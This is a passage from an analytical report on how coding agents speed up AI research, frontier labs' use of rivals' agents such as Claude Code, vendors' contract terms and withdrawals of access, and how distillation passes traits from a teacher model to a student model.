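All three cases are below Anthropic's figure of more than 90% for code, as expected, since code is only part of the work. They also imply smaller speedups. Suppose that for every eight hours of work an agent takes over, a person spends one hour directing and checking it. By Amdahl's law, the whole job then goes about 1.4 times as fast in the low case, 2 times in the middle case and 3 times in the high case. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 is between the middle and high cases.

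Cotra's tenfold gain is much harder to reconcile with these estimates. Even if supervising agents took no time, the high case would give only a 4.2-fold speed-up. To reach tenfold by taking over existing work, agents would have to do at least 90% of it, including making many of the decisions. They might instead be making researchers' work better as well as faster, for instance by running checks that people used to skip, and Anthropic's models have improved since the company collected the index's data. But the simplest way to reduce the gap is to suppose that agents caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, which somewhat supports Tadepalli and nostalgebraist.

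A comparison with METR's own number leads to a similar conclusion. If computing power is fixed, Greenblatt's formula converts speed-ups of 1.4, 2 and 3 into a pace of progress about 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 times its earlier rate. METR's figures imply that AI raised the pace to about 1.7 times, near the result for a threefold speed-up. But if the formula covers only software progress, as Tadepalli uses it, and software accounts for half of all progress, even a threefold speed-up raises the overall pace to only about 1.4 times.

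### Developers with less access or weaker tools

These figures come from two unusually well-placed companies, and the estimate applies OpenAI's pattern of use to Anthropic's totals. No outside evaluator has published a comparable assessment of research speed at OpenAI. The 1.4 that METR obtained with all developers' models is another estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, so it isn't a rate for the rest of the industry.

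A developer that rents its agent from Anthropic starts with an older model than Anthropic's staff, who can use new models before their release and some that are never released. The amount of compute differs too. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. That is a loose comparison with ordinary users. A well-funded rival would be much closer to Anthropic's level of use, but it would still pay for tokens that Anthropic's staff can use at cost.

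If a weaker tool made a developer's agents work one automation level lower on every task, AL4 tasks would become AL3 and AL3 tasks would become AL2. With the other middle assumptions unchanged, the share of engineering would fall from 57% to 28%, and the speed-up from 2 to about 1.3. A renter with a current public model would probably lose less than a full level on routine coding. It might lose more on work with its own training systems, which a vendor's engineers have never seen or tuned the agent to handle.

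Agents could do a larger share of the engineering at a small developer than at Anthropic if the developer follows published methods and uses open-source training software. Its problems would resemble the agents' training data, and it would have fewer private systems to explain to them. This would not mean that the developer was catching up, because reproducing a known method is easier than finding a new one, and with fewer chips it can test fewer of the ideas that its agents help turn into code.

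## Reports of teams that build models with a rival's tools

Google makes its own coding agents, yet some of the people who build Gemini, its main family of models, have used Claude Code, a rival's agent. Most of what is publicly known about this comes from employees who spoke to journalists anonymously. Their accounts are better evidence that the tool was used than of how much of a model's code it wrote.

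The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report from April, gives the fullest account. Google barred most of its staff from using competing tools such as Claude Code and Codex because of security concerns. One former employee said people could ask for an exception if they showed a business case. Three former employees said some teams at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used Claude Code, including teams working on Gemini, internal applications and open-source models.

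Engineers reportedly threatened to leave if Google ended this access. A threat to resign is easy to make, but this one suggests that they thought Claude Code was clearly better than what Google offered them. One of the former employees argued for exceptions, saying, "You want the best people to use the best tool, even inside Google."

A Google spokesperson replied that many staff had adopted internal tools such as Antigravity, the company's coding platform, and that these tools were speeding up model development. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, rejected claims that Google lagged in adopting AI. Neither reply contradicts the former employees, since tens of thousands of people could be using Antigravity while a few dozen Gemini engineers prefer Claude Code.

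Adoption is also hard to judge from the number of users. A former employee told Bloomberg that Google considered AI use in performance reviews, and that engineers who tried the internal tools often ran into limits because teams were competing for computing power. Some engineers may therefore have opened the tools mainly to satisfy a reviewer, and others may have wanted to use them more than the limits allowed.

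The three former employees' accounts agree, so some Gemini engineers probably did use Claude Code. But the former employees can't say whether the practice continued after they left. The report also gives no number of engineers or list of tasks, so the accounts could describe ten people tidying up their scripts or several hundred writing training code. Google could resolve these questions by counting merged lines by tool, as Anthropic does for Claude.

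### Why Google restricted Claude Code

An engineer who used Claude Code on Gemini's training system would send parts of that system to a competitor's model. Training code can reveal unpublished methods.

Google also had reason to want its engineers to use its own tools, because using a product is a good way to improve it. When an engineer gives an internal agent a real task and fixes its mistakes, Google learns what Gemini gets wrong. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, told Bloomberg that a company that wins at coding one year gets the raw data it needs to win at model capability the next.

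Exceptions for DeepMind weaken this second benefit. The people who build Gemini are best placed to understand its failures, and they don't see those failures while working in Claude Code. But if Claude Code is the better tool, taking it away would slow their efforts to make Gemini catch up. Amazon, which also makes both models and coding tools, had restricted its engineers too. By May 2026 it had decided to let them use Claude Code and Codex, according to Orosz (2026) in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*.

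### Google's coding team

Google responded mainly by trying to make the exceptions unnecessary. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* describes a DeepMind team that set out to improve Gemini at long programming tasks, such as writing software from scratch. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had run pre-training for DeepMind's models, led the team. Google formed it partly because its own researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better.

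Google co-founder Sergey Brin was directly involved. In a memo, he told staff that they had to turn Google's models into "primary developers" of code, and required every Gemini engineer to use internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks. Google also ranked teams by how much they used Jetski, an internal coding tool. All these details come from reporting by The Information. McNamee's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* notes that three sources named Borgeaud as the leader, but attributes the account of Brin's involvement to a single source.

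Brin's rule set a minimum for the use of Google's agents but, as described, did not forbid Claude Code. A Gemini engineer with an exception could have used the internal agent for the long tasks and Anthropic's for everything else. Teams can also climb a usage ranking by running the tool more often, whether or not the output is good.

Google's more promising way to compete was to rely more on models trained on its private code, which looks very different from the public code on which developers usually train coding agents. This training should give a model information about Google's internal systems that an outside agent has to gather again in each session. Google can't release these models, presumably because they could reproduce private code, but it can use them to build the ones it does release. An internal model could therefore be more useful to a Gemini engineer than a stronger model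 from Anthropic, at least for work on Google's training systems.

By July 2026 Google was reorganising the team. The Information reported in *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team Amid Struggle to Catch Up With Anthropic* that the group, which began as a short-term effort, was getting a formal structure and a wider task that included making presentations as well as code. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis and had been working on AI coding in April, had left the effort for Anthropic in June.

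In August, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and that three DeepMind engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritize coding. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding and agentic work.

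These reports do not prove that the restrictions on Claude Code held Gemini back. The engineers were complaining about Gemini's coding ability, which is a separate problem from a lack of tools for the people building it. If anything, the delays show that access to Claude Code on some Gemini teams was not enough to keep a release on schedule. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the model would have been even later without that access.

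In September 2026, Google gave its engineers more access to Claude Opus 5 for internal coding, according to *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026). Employees had told Business Insider about the change, and this time Google confirmed part of their account. A spokesperson said that engineers could use selected outside models alongside Gemini for specialised work. Gemini remained the main model, and Google set quotas on the use of Claude.

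The September arrangement also changed which company supplies the harness. In April, a DeepMind engineer using Claude Code got both the model and the harness from Anthropic. Engineers now use Claude through Google's Antigravity, so Anthropic supplies only the model. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, those engineers could switch to Gemini and keep working in the same program. Google may therefore have become less operationally dependent on Anthropic for each engineer who uses Claude, even as it let more engineers use it. The quotas limit how much code Claude can write, but estimating Claude's share of Gemini's code from them would require knowing their size and how they apply to the Gemini teams.

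### Meta's rules for its model builders

Meta let its staff use Claude Code far more freely. Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* reported that about 60,000 of Meta's roughly 78,000 employees were using it earlier in 2026. The company was on course to spend billions of dollars on AI tools that year. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) reported that in June Meta told about 6,000 employees it was building a system to track each worker's AI use, set budgets and limit spending.

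The evidence about Meta's model builders is stronger than the evidence about Google's because it comes from internal documents, which The Information described in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation*. According to the documents, Meta set strict limits on how engineers in its applied AI engineering division could use Claude and Codex. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks altogether because output from the rival models might get into its training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

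The division was building MetaCode, an agent meant to replace Claude Code and Codex inside Meta, so it had to use its rivals' tools without letting MetaCode learn from them. The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) adds that Google had capped Meta's use of Gemini for coding and chatbots because Google was short of capacity, so Meta could not count on it as a third supplier.

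Meta's policy bars engineers from using AI output to create test tasks or analyse code, according to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex to keep rival AI*. Developers use test tasks to train and grade coding models, so a task that Claude wrote could pass Claude's standard for a correct answer on to those models.

The order to pause shows that Meta's engineers had been using rival models in work close to its training data, but it doesn't show that any of the models' output entered that data. Meta said it had clear rules for using AI tools responsibly, but having rules is poor evidence of how carefully people followed them before or after the memo.

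### Meta's move to its own agents

Meta also began collecting training data from its own engineers. Maher Saba, who runs the applied AI engineering division, asked engineers across the company to produce at least one reviewed code change a week as part of a push to get thousands of them using MetaCode. When the model made a mistake, Meta encouraged them to fix it and submit the correction. The Information reported in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI in Coding* that Saba said the corrections had already improved the coding of Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1. Meta also planned to use them to post-train a later model.

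This is the clearest example of why a developer might prefer its own agent even when a rival's is better. Meta can train on the corrections its engineers make to MetaCode's work, but when they use Claude Code, it gets little beyond the finished change. The method depends on engineers writing the corrections themselves. An engineer in a hurry could ask Claude Code to fix MetaCode's mistake and submit the result, which would put a rival's output into the training data.

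On 5 August Meta introduced Muse Code, a coding agent that runs in a terminal and uses a newer model, Muse Spark 1.2 (Campbell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*). By early October the number of Meta employees using Claude Code had halved to about 30,000, while more than 30,000 were using MetaCode and more than 6,000 were using Muse Code, according to *Meta、微软设法减少员工对Claude依赖* (鲍), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The groups may overlap, since an engineer can use all three.

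Meta's own tools probably account for much of the drop, but Meta introduced them around the same time as a cost-cutting campaign and a round of layoffs. The layoffs, in the spring, affected about 10% of the workforce, or roughly 7,800 people. Even if all of them had used Claude Code, their departure would explain only about a quarter of the drop. Kanchwala reports that Meta achieved most of the drop by nudging staff towards the in-house agents.

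According to 鲍, Meta was still spending heavily on Claude Code, with a bill of more than $105 million over 28 days, or almost $1.4 billion a year. For 30,000 users and 20 working days, that is about $175 per person per day, or 7% of the $2,400 a day that the median OpenAI researcher used in October at list prices.

That average could hide a small group of very heavy users. If Meta paid list prices and 2,000 of its engineers used Claude Code as much as the median OpenAI researcher used agents, those engineers would account for $96 million of the $105 million, and the other 28,000 users would be spending about $16 each per working day. Moderate use by everyone could equally produce the same total. So even a precise bill can't show whether the people training Meta's models had moved to MetaCode or were still using Claude heavily.

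### Microsoft, Chinese and European developers, and start-ups

Microsoft has also been trying to use less Claude. Microsoft and Meta are among Anthropic's biggest corporate customers, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*. Microsoft had expected to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on Claude for its own staff but has since cut that projection by about a third. A spokesperson said the company was directing employees to its own GitHub Copilot, though engineers could still choose other models.

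These figures are weak evidence of how Microsoft builds its models, because the projected spending covers Claude inside Microsoft's Copilot as well as Claude Code, for employees throughout the company. An engineer who moves to GitHub Copilot still uses a rival's tool if they select Claude there. OpenAI and xAI also used Claude before they lost access to it.

The best-known allegation against a Chinese developer is Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba carried out the largest known distillation attack. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, so the accusation does not reliably show which coding agents Alibaba's engineers use. A company could train on Claude's answers while its engineers wrote all their code with an in-house agent, or its engineers could use Claude Code every day without anyone training a model on the results.

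The findings about Google and Meta cannot be assumed to hold for Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek in China or Mistral in France. These companies train models that can write code, so their engineers could use those models, but Google's engineers had that option too and some still preferred Claude Code. A first-hand statement from one of these companies would be most useful if it named the agent, the team and the agent's share of merged changes. A general remark that staff rely on the company's own model would be less useful because it could serve as advertising.

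Smaller companies have less reason to stick to one tool. Keith Zhai, co-founder of the start-up TinyFish, told Bloomberg that many engineers in Silicon Valley switch between Claude Code and Codex to see which gives the better result. This is one founder's impression, and TinyFish makes web agents, so its needs may differ from those of a company training a large model. A team that uses both tools could keep working if either vendor withdrew its agent. However, The Decoder notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit customers from using their models' output to build competing systems.

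## Contract terms and withdrawals of access

Vendors' standard terms ban customers from building competing systems. A smaller developer agrees to these terms when it buys a coding agent, including what the vendor can do if it decides that the developer has become a rival. Google, Meta and Microsoft are large enough to negotiate their own contracts, so the standard terms aren't enough to determine whether their use of Claude Code is a breach.

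### What the standard terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid business customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". The terms give training a competing model as only one example, so the ban applies even if nothing Claude writes goes into the training data. Engineers who pay for Claude Code themselves face a similar ban under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

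Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, customers may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products, where output is what OpenAI's models produce. "Develop" covers more than "train", so the ban is broader than it looks beside Anthropic's rule. If Codex repairs a program that trains a chatbot, for example, the repair is output, and the customer is using it to develop the chatbot. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, so some details may have changed.

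Cursor's *Terms of Service* forbid customers from using the tool or its output to develop or train a model that competes with Cursor's service. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, dates this rule to June 2025, when Cursor was mainly an editor that ran other companies' models. Cursor now has its own models, so the rule could apply to any new model that writes code well. Google has a similar ban, so switching to Gemini would not avoid the problem.

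| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | Building a competing product, including a model | Developing a competing model with the output, with two exceptions | Developing or training a competing model with the tool or its output |
| Owner of the output | Customer | Customer | Customer, as far as Cursor has rights to give |
| Vendor's training on customer's code | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer agrees | Only if the customer agrees |
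| Ending access | 30 days' notice for any reason, or suspension for a suspected breach | Suspension for a breach, or termination if the customer doesn't fix it within 30 days | At any time, without notice |
| Raising list prices | 30 days after posting | 14 days after posting | Advance notice of no fixed length |

Anthropic's terms don't define "competing". The company sells a chatbot, a coding agent and access to its models, so a literal reading would cover many software companies. Cursor sold access to Claude while competing with Claude Code. Anthropic must therefore have approved or tolerated some competing uses, and a developer without written approval depends on that tolerance.

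Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* first tells customers that they need written permission to train or develop AI models with its services. But it then says, more in line with the contract, that they may train models that don't compete with Claude, such as tools for summarising text or detecting anomalies.

### Three uses of an agent

Read literally, the standard terms for Claude Code and Codex both forbid using the tool to fix a bug in a competing model's training script. Suppose a start-up that has accepted these terms is training a general chatbot. Its training script crashes whenever it saves a copy of the model, and an engineer has Claude Code fix the bug. Claude's text never enters the training data, but the start-up is still using Claude to build a competing product. If the engineer used Codex instead, the repaired lines would be output that helped to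 develop a competing model.

The help page seems more lenient, since its examples of forbidden uses mostly concern models trained on Claude's answers. But when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in 2025, it called the use of Anthropic's coding tools by OpenAI's technical staff before the launch of GPT-5 a direct violation of its terms. Anthropic is therefore willing to treat ordinary engineering as a breach, at least when the customer is a major rival.

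Next, the start-up has an agent write 10,000 programming problems with solutions and trains the chatbot on them. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly forbid this, and so does Cursor if the chatbot competes with its service.

The answer is less obvious if the agent only labels web pages as good or bad, and the start-up trains a small filter on those labels to choose the chatbot's training data. OpenAI makes an exception for models that mainly classify data, provided the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. The start-up could argue that it used OpenAI's output only to train an exempt filter, and that the filter's scores are not OpenAI's output. Anthropic also allows customers to build classifiers, but the argument is weaker under its contract because the start-up would still be using Claude to build a competing chatbot.

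Finally, the start-up has the agent grade the chatbot's answers. If the grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, the chatbot learns directly from the vendor's output, which the terms forbid. If the grades only go into a report, they don't train the chatbot, but the start-up might still use the report to decide which version to improve or release, which is part of developing a model. Anthropic said in 2025 that OpenAI could keep using Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so it does distinguish testing from building. But that concession was about comparing models and may not cover a rival that regularly uses Claude to grade its own model.

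### Ownership and enforcement

The start-up would not obviously lose its rights to the code by breaching the terms. OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to the customer without conditions. Anthropic does so "subject to Customer's compliance", which would let it argue that a customer in breach never received those rights. But Anthropic also disclaims any rights it receives in the customer's content, which makes that argument hard to win.

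In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that copyright law largely does not protect model outputs, so it is unclear what a vendor is licensing. They found that model developers had suspended accounts but had not sought damages or court orders to enforce their terms of use. They expect bans on competition to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses.

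The contracts limit what a vendor could recover. Anthropic's terms rule out claims for lost profits and cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A start-up that had spent $200,000 on Claude Code in that period would owe at most $200,000 for a breach, even if its competing chatbot took far more than that in sales from Claude. OpenAI's agreement allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks its restrictions, but the same twelve-month cap applies unless the customer was grossly negligent or broke the rules deliberately.

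The start-up might also lose some legal protection. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that Claude's output infringes intellectual property, but only if they used Claude within its terms. It also excludes claims that arise from the customer modifying the output or combining it with other technology. Engineers do both with most training code, so this exclusion could affect even customers who follow the terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer API customers similar protection, except where the customer knew or should have known of the infringement.

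Suspension is a stronger remedy because a vendor can impose it without going to court. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the ban on competing products, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It can also suspend service if continuing would materially increase its costs. OpenAI's standard agreement runs for a fixed term, and neither side can end it early without a cause such as an unrepaired breach. A developer with a year left on that agreement has more secure access than one on Anthropic's standard terms, provided OpenAI doesn't consider the developer a competitor.

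### What the vendor may keep

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor promise not to train on code that an agent sends them unless the customer agrees, but they may still store it.

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days when customers use its "covered models", which it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos from June 2026 onwards. Automated systems check the stored text for harmful use. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the retention rule overrides any zero-retention promise a customer had already negotiated. A rival developer therefore had to choose between using Anthropic's best models and making sure Anthropic held no copy of its training code.

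Businesses objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, and Anthropic has started to relax it. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that a new system will eventually offer the privacy of zero retention while still checking for misuse. One option lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal applications with zero retention, but Anthropic may withdraw this arrangement. In August, OpenAI announced its own way of monitoring use without keeping prompts.

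OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days after a contract ends. It may keep content that breaks its restrictions if the law requires it to or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services. Those restrictions include the ban on competing models, so OpenAI could try to keep code that Codex wrote for a rival's training system and use it as evidence in a dispute.

Cursor may collect usage data, meaning technical logs and what it learns from them, but not prompts or code. SpaceX, which owns Cursor, could still use this data to learn which models a competing developer's engineers prefer and how heavily they use them.

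### Four withdrawals

Vendors have used their power to withdraw access several times. Three cases involved Anthropic's models and one involved OpenAI's.

| Who was to lose what | Date | Notice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, most of its direct access to Claude | June 2025 | Less than five days, according to Windsurf | OpenAI's reported plan to buy Windsurf, and scarce computing power |
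| OpenAI, its access to Claude | Late July 2025 | No public notice | Use by OpenAI's technical staff broke the terms |
| xAI, Claude inside Cursor | January 2026 | None that staff knew of | A new policy towards Anthropic's major competitors, according to Cursor |
| Cursor, OpenAI's models | Announced 28 August 2026 for 12 November | 76 days | SpaceX, the new owner, might not keep to the terms |

Windsurf, like Cursor, sold a code editor that ran other companies' models. Anthropic cut back Windsurf's access to Claude after a report that OpenAI would buy the company. OpenAI did not yet own Windsurf, but Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf looked for capacity elsewhere and told some users to connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, the start-up Cognition bought Windsurf, and Claude returned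 to the editor. The episode shows that a vendor can act quickly on a report about a customer's future owner. It is weak evidence about model building, because Windsurf mainly lost a model it sold to its customers.

OpenAI lost its access to Claude about a week before it released GPT-5 on 7 August. The model must have been nearly finished by then, so losing access could hardly have delayed it. OpenAI described its use of Claude as normal benchmarking and safety work, and its engineers also had Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

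The xAI case is more informative because engineers at a frontier developer suddenly lost access to models they used through Cursor. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that productivity would suffer, but that the loss would push the company to develop its own coding product and models. The engineers still had Cursor, so they could switch to another company's model and continue working the same day, probably with worse results on some tasks.

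### SpaceX buys Cursor

xAI released an early version of a terminal-based coding agent on 14 May 2026, about four months after losing Claude, according to Noqta's *xAI Launches Grok Build* (2026). Wu's prediction about building its own tools had come true, though xAI already had a model for coding and might have built an agent anyway. Claude Code and Codex had shown how much money such agents could make.

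Cursor was also trying to depend less on its suppliers. The investor Tunguz pointed out that Cursor got its models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all sold competing products, and that this reduced its profit margins. Cursor released its first Composer model in October 2025, before xAI lost access to Claude, so that loss can't have prompted Cursor to start building its own models. Windsurf's experience may have encouraged it to do so, but the cost of buying models from competitors was a sufficient reason.

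Cursor released the newer Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026. Hisokawa (2026), in *Composer 2.5 Launches in Grok Build, Targets Coding Market*, reports that the company expanded its use of reinforcement learning and trained the model on harder artificial coding tasks. In one kind of task, the model had to rebuild a program feature, and automatic tests determined the reward. By 1 June, users of xAI's agent could also select Composer 2.5.

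SpaceX absorbed xAI in February and later obtained an option to buy Cursor. Tunguz described the arrangement as a $10 billion bet on Cursor's access to developers, which xAI had failed to keep. Shah and Kalia of Reuters reported that SpaceX announced in June that it would buy Anysphere, Cursor's maker, for $60 billion in its own shares. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (Channel Insider, 2026).

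The two companies had started working together on models before then. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* describes the July release of a model trained on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. Six months after xAI's engineers lost access to Claude in Cursor, their company was training models with Cursor's maker. Most developers who lose access to a tool could not respond by training models with the company that makes it.

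### The deadline of 12 November

OpenAI gave notice two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. It cited a contract that Twitter had broken after Elon Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI praised Cursor's team and did not accuse Cursor of breaking any terms.

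The contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI chose the latest date it could. That date was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, which suggests that the period was 90 days. Cursor's users therefore had far more warning than Windsurf's, largely because the contract happened to allow it. European law would not have helped them much. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

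The planned cut-off was also only partial. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that developers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. They would then have contracted directly with OpenAI and paid its prices. Cursor put OpenAI's share of its user traffic at only about 5%, which would have limited the damage, though Cursor had an interest in making the loss seem small.

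AlternativeTo reported that OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it on 12 November, so the episode provides no evidence of how a team performs after losing OpenAI's models. Even so, the uncertainty would have led a careful customer to spend the autumn preparing for a cut-off, and that customer still can't rule out a later one.

OpenAI had also decided not to provide Cursor with future models, including Astra. A vendor can weaken a rival's tool this way without cutting off existing access, because a team that keeps its current model falls behind competitors that get newer ones.

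Anthropic's policy has not removed Claude from all of SpaceX's products, since SpaceX's terminal tool can still use it. Customers of those products may have access that SpaceX's own model builders lack. The software company MindStudio reports that Anthropic buys computing power from xAI, so Anthropic also has a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX. If Anthropic withdrew Claude from those products, SpaceX could respond when that deal came up for renewal.

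### Signs of delay

None of the affected model developers stopped releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on schedule and has released many models since. xAI, now part of SpaceX, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and then Grok 4.6. MindStudio reports that xAI had finished training Grok 4.7.

Grok 5 missed the release date Musk had given, the first quarter of 2026, and in July the company presented Grok 4.5 as its smartest model yet. Losing Claude in January might have contributed to the delay, but Musk had already postponed Grok 5 from the end of 2025, while xAI's engineers still had Claude. xAI also went through a merger in February and lost several co-founders, including Wu. Either of these could delay a model more than losing a coding tool would.

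Tunguz's figures on the use of xAI's models are similarly hard to interpret. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, xAI's weekly volume fell from nearly 6 trillion tokens in November 2025 to 0.6 trillion in April 2026. xAI lost access to Claude during this period, but Tunguz attributes the fall to competing models. The figures measure how often customers chose Grok, which depends on prices and promotions as well as on how fast xAI's engineers worked.

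Even a substantial loss of productivity might not show in release dates. In the middle-case estimate given earlier, moving to a tool one automation level weaker cuts the engineering speed-up from 2 times to about 1.3 times, so a team would do 35% less work in a month. It would then need about ten days to catch up, using a tool as good as the one it lost. If it had to wait four months for that tool, as long as xAI took to release its own agent, it would lose about six weeks. xAI probably lost less, because agents were weaker in January 2026 than when Anthropic collected the data behind that estimate. The delay to a finished model would be smaller still, because limited computing power also slows development.

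A delay of a few weeks is well within the usual uncertainty of a release schedule, so the absence of clear slips rules out a severe disruption but does not rule out a real loss of productivity. Wu's message is the best direct evidence of that loss, but it was a forecast, and xAI never published measurements of whether its engineers slowed down.

### Replacing an agent

The harness is easier to replace than the model. xAI published the code of its terminal agent on 15 July 2026, and Amplifying's *Grok Build* notes that a team can run the agent with a model on its own machines. Willison (2026) found that the agent included tools copied from Codex and OpenCode, another agent with public code, under licences that appeared to allow this. A vendor can't take back a harness that a team has already downloaded, but the team still needs a model that works well in it.

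Grok 4.6 shows how close a substitute can come. The technology site tbreak compares it with strong versions of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 69.9% | Fable 5: 70.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 61.3% | Fable 5: 63.6% |
| APEX-Agents | 57.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56.7% |
| DeepSWE | 65.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 26% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34.6% |

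A team that lost Fable 5 would hardly notice the difference on the first two tests, but it would on the last two, where GPT-5.6 Sol leads by seven to nine points. CursorBench is Cursor's own test, so Cursor may have tuned Grok's training towards similar tasks. None of these tests measures how well a model handles a particular company's training system, which is what a model builder most needs to know. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so a developer that matches Fable 5 may still be behind what Anthropic's own engineers use.

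Price is less of an obstacle to switching models. Grok 4.6 starts at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $2.60 with Grok and $8 with Sol. The larger obstacle is probably the time engineers need to rewrite instructions, learn where the new model makes mistakes and check its work more carefully for a while.

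A downloaded model protects a team from losing access better than a second rented agent does, because no company can switch it off remotely. Cursor built Composer 2 from a downloaded model, which gave it an alternative to its suppliers without paying to train a model from scratch. A small developer could do the same if the model's licence allowed it and the developer could afford the chips to run the model and accept a weaker agent on some tasks.

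A backup also helps when a vendor is forced to cut off access. On 12 June 2026, a US government order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and both were still unavailable six days later, according to Zyvop's *This Week in AI* (2026). Anthropic's terms let it end service immediately when the law prohibits providing it, so the 30 days' notice would not have protected a customer. Both models later returned, but a team that needed to repair a training run that week would have needed another agent.

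## What a finished model inherits from the tools that helped build it

When a US government order took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, any model that engineers had built with its help would have kept running. A finished model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and a program that uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. Neither normally depends on the coding agent that helped write the training code, so a vendor can't shut down a team's trained models by cutting off its access to the agent.

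A coding agent may have influenced the finished model's weights through training examples it wrote, or through code it wrote to select examples or score the model's behaviour. The share of code an agent wrote is a poor guide to this influence, because ten lines of a reward function can affect the model more than 10,000 lines of a dashboard.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation is the most direct route. A developer sends prompts to a teacher model, saves the answers and trains a student to produce them. Training lowers

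loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the words or word fragments of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives to each one. The loss falls whenever the student's predictions move closer to the teacher's text, whether that text is a correct repair to a program or a favourite turn of phrase. A developer who wants only the teacher's skill may get its habits as well.

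According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a developer can cheaply reproduce most or all of a stronger model's performance by training another model to imitate it. The savings are especially large for skills the stronger model learned through reinforcement learning, because imitating a skill costs far less than discovering it by trial and error. AI companies therefore have a reason to distill their own models and to forbid rivals from distilling them.

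Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba carried out the largest known distillation attack. A vendor can tell from its logs that a group of accounts sent many prompts, and whether the prompts look like material for a training set, but not what anyone did with the answers. An accused developer can reply that it was only testing the model, as OpenAI did when Anthropic cut off its access in 2025. Heavy use of Claude Code for ordinary engineering would also produce a lot of traffic.

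A student's writing also provides some evidence of which model taught it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes an experiment on small students with known teachers. The researchers identified each candidate teacher's ten most distinctive grammatical patterns, then looked for them in the students' answers to new prompts. The students tended to reproduce their own teacher's patterns more than the other candidates'. A commercial model would be harder to trace because it learns from many sources, including web pages where people have posted Claude's answers. A model's resemblance to Claude is therefore weak evidence that its developer distilled Claude on purpose.

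### Traits that pass through unrelated data

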